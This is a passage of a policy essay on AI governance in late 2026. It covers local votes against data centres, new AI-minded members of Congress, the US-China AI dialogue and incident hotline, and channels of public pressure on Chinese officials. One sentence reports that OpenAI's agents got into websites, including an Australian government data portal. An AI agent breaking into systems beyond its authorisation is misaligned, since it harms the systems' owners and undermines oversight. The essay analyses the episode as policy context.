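Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data centres. These votes are the clearest example of public pressure, because residents made the decision themselves and no company could negotiate a weaker version with a governor afterwards. The restrictions make computing power slower or more expensive to build, at least locally. But the United States has more than 19,000 municipal governments, so a developer can look for a site elsewhere. Even if the restrictions spread, they would mostly raise costs for all American developers without making it less valuable to be first. Companies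 that had already built their data centres might gain an advantage over newcomers.

The elections will also bring people with experience of AI law into Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law.

Most of the winners whose plans NDTV Profit describes want safeguards rather than a slowdown. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, promised "transparency, accountability, and technical standards". Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, has a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, has concerns about AI but wants to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". All three could vote for a law that does not slow the race.

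On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, adding that "it can't wait until 2027". Her reaction suggests that a warning from inside the industry can still prompt a politician to speak, though her post did not commit anyone else to anything.

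The new Congress does not meet until January, when the Democrats will be able to replace Johnson as Speaker. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters on this issue than of the industry's campaign money. He works for a progressive advocacy group, so he has reason to hope for that outcome. Jesse Hunt, who speaks for the industry-backed Leading the Future, answered that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Both could be right, since a bill could win the votes of frightened members and still fall short of 60 in the Senate. In the weeks after the election, the most concrete federal step on safety was a meeting on 3 December where officials and the accord's signatories discussed dates for audits that the companies had already promised.

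### A hotline and a dialogue with Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led further talks in the United States in September 2026. These were the first AI dialogue to form part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump met Xi in Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

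*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical texts describing the agreement. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026". Neither text limits the development or release of models.

The channel is a sensible response, because OpenAI's agents had just got into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company in the same way, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was an accident. A telephone line would help only if somebody with authority answered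 it and both sides agreed on what to report, but the September texts do not define an incident.

Chinese participants seem to have seen the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists three subjects for the November talks. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, and its post draws on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators:

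- What counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
- Which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to.
- How to bring AI into wider exchanges between the two countries and give other countries a say.

If the governments agreed on reporting deadlines and consequences for missing them, they would have a modest form of verification. Each would also learn about the other's accidents, which might correct the belief that only the other side's AI is dangerous.

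It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that it was still planned.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA points out that the agreement is not in any written statement from the meeting. The official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for both countries to keep AI "under human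 control".

Even if Bessent's version is accurate, the agreement would restrict armies very little. A general could comply by personally ordering an invasion, and then leave thousands of individual strikes to autonomous drones. The agreement would extend the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons to other major operations, but again without inspections.

Bessent made clear that none of this would affect competition. In the same interview he said that American developers must keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the government was tightening limits on chips. The incident channel may prevent a war over an accident, which would be a great benefit, but it does not reduce what a company or state gains by getting a better model a month sooner. It could even make racing a little easier to tolerate by making accidents less dangerous.

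Public pressure played little visible part in these talks. Fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the September summit's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), and the hacking incidents gave officials a specific problem to discuss. Trump's belief that the United States is ahead probably helped too. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that this belief gives Trump "more leeway" to approve discussions, but Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

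### How pressure reaches Chinese officials

Chinese voters can't remove a leader who ignores their worries about AI, but officials do respond to some kinds of public pressure. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) asked more than 2,000 Chinese county governments for help with welfare payments. About a third answered an ordinary request, and more answered when the writer threatened to organise a group complaint or report the county to its superiors. The study covered local services, where officials fear trouble from above, and a national technology strategy is much harder to influence.

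Experts can reach China's leaders more directly. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture on AI to the Politburo, a group of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. At the same session, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, but much of his speech was about making China self-reliant in AI. Scientists with such access can therefore help speed up AI development as easily as slow it down.

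Informal contacts may matter too. Yuyuan Tantian had spoken with a former OpenAI engineer, a leading participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, and the California state senator Jerry McNerney. McNerney suggested that California could begin building trust and common rules while Washington moved slowly. The post concluded that cooperation was more likely than it had been a few months earlier. An account so closely linked to the state would probably not publish that if Chinese officials wanted to discourage the talks.

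The Soviet experts Evangelista studied were most successful when they only had to convince one powerful leader. Chinese scientists may have the same advantage, but also the same weakness, because they can't appeal to voters if Xi loses interest.

The party's concern for control also gives Chinese leaders a political reason for caution that leaders in Washington lack. They want to control what people can read and organise as well as what machines do, and these aims can lead to similar rules. Since 2023, companies offering the public an AI service that can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, mainly so that the government can control content. The procedure can delay a launch in China, but it does not stop a company from training a better model in the meantime.

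American calls for a slowdown may do little to strengthen this concern. Asked about them in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI. Chinese experts might seem to side with America if they repeated Amodei's argument. They could more safely propose rules that apply to both countries and are based on Xi's own words about human control.

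This approach would suit a subject that Abiri suggests, namely what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had also said in early November that he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging practices binds nobody, but a common requirement could reduce what a company gains by hurrying. If both countries required 60 days of testing, a company that would otherwise have tested for 20 days could no longer gain 40 days on a rival that tested for 60. It could still use the unreleased model to help build the next one, so the rule would slow the contest for customers more than the contest to build superhuman AI.
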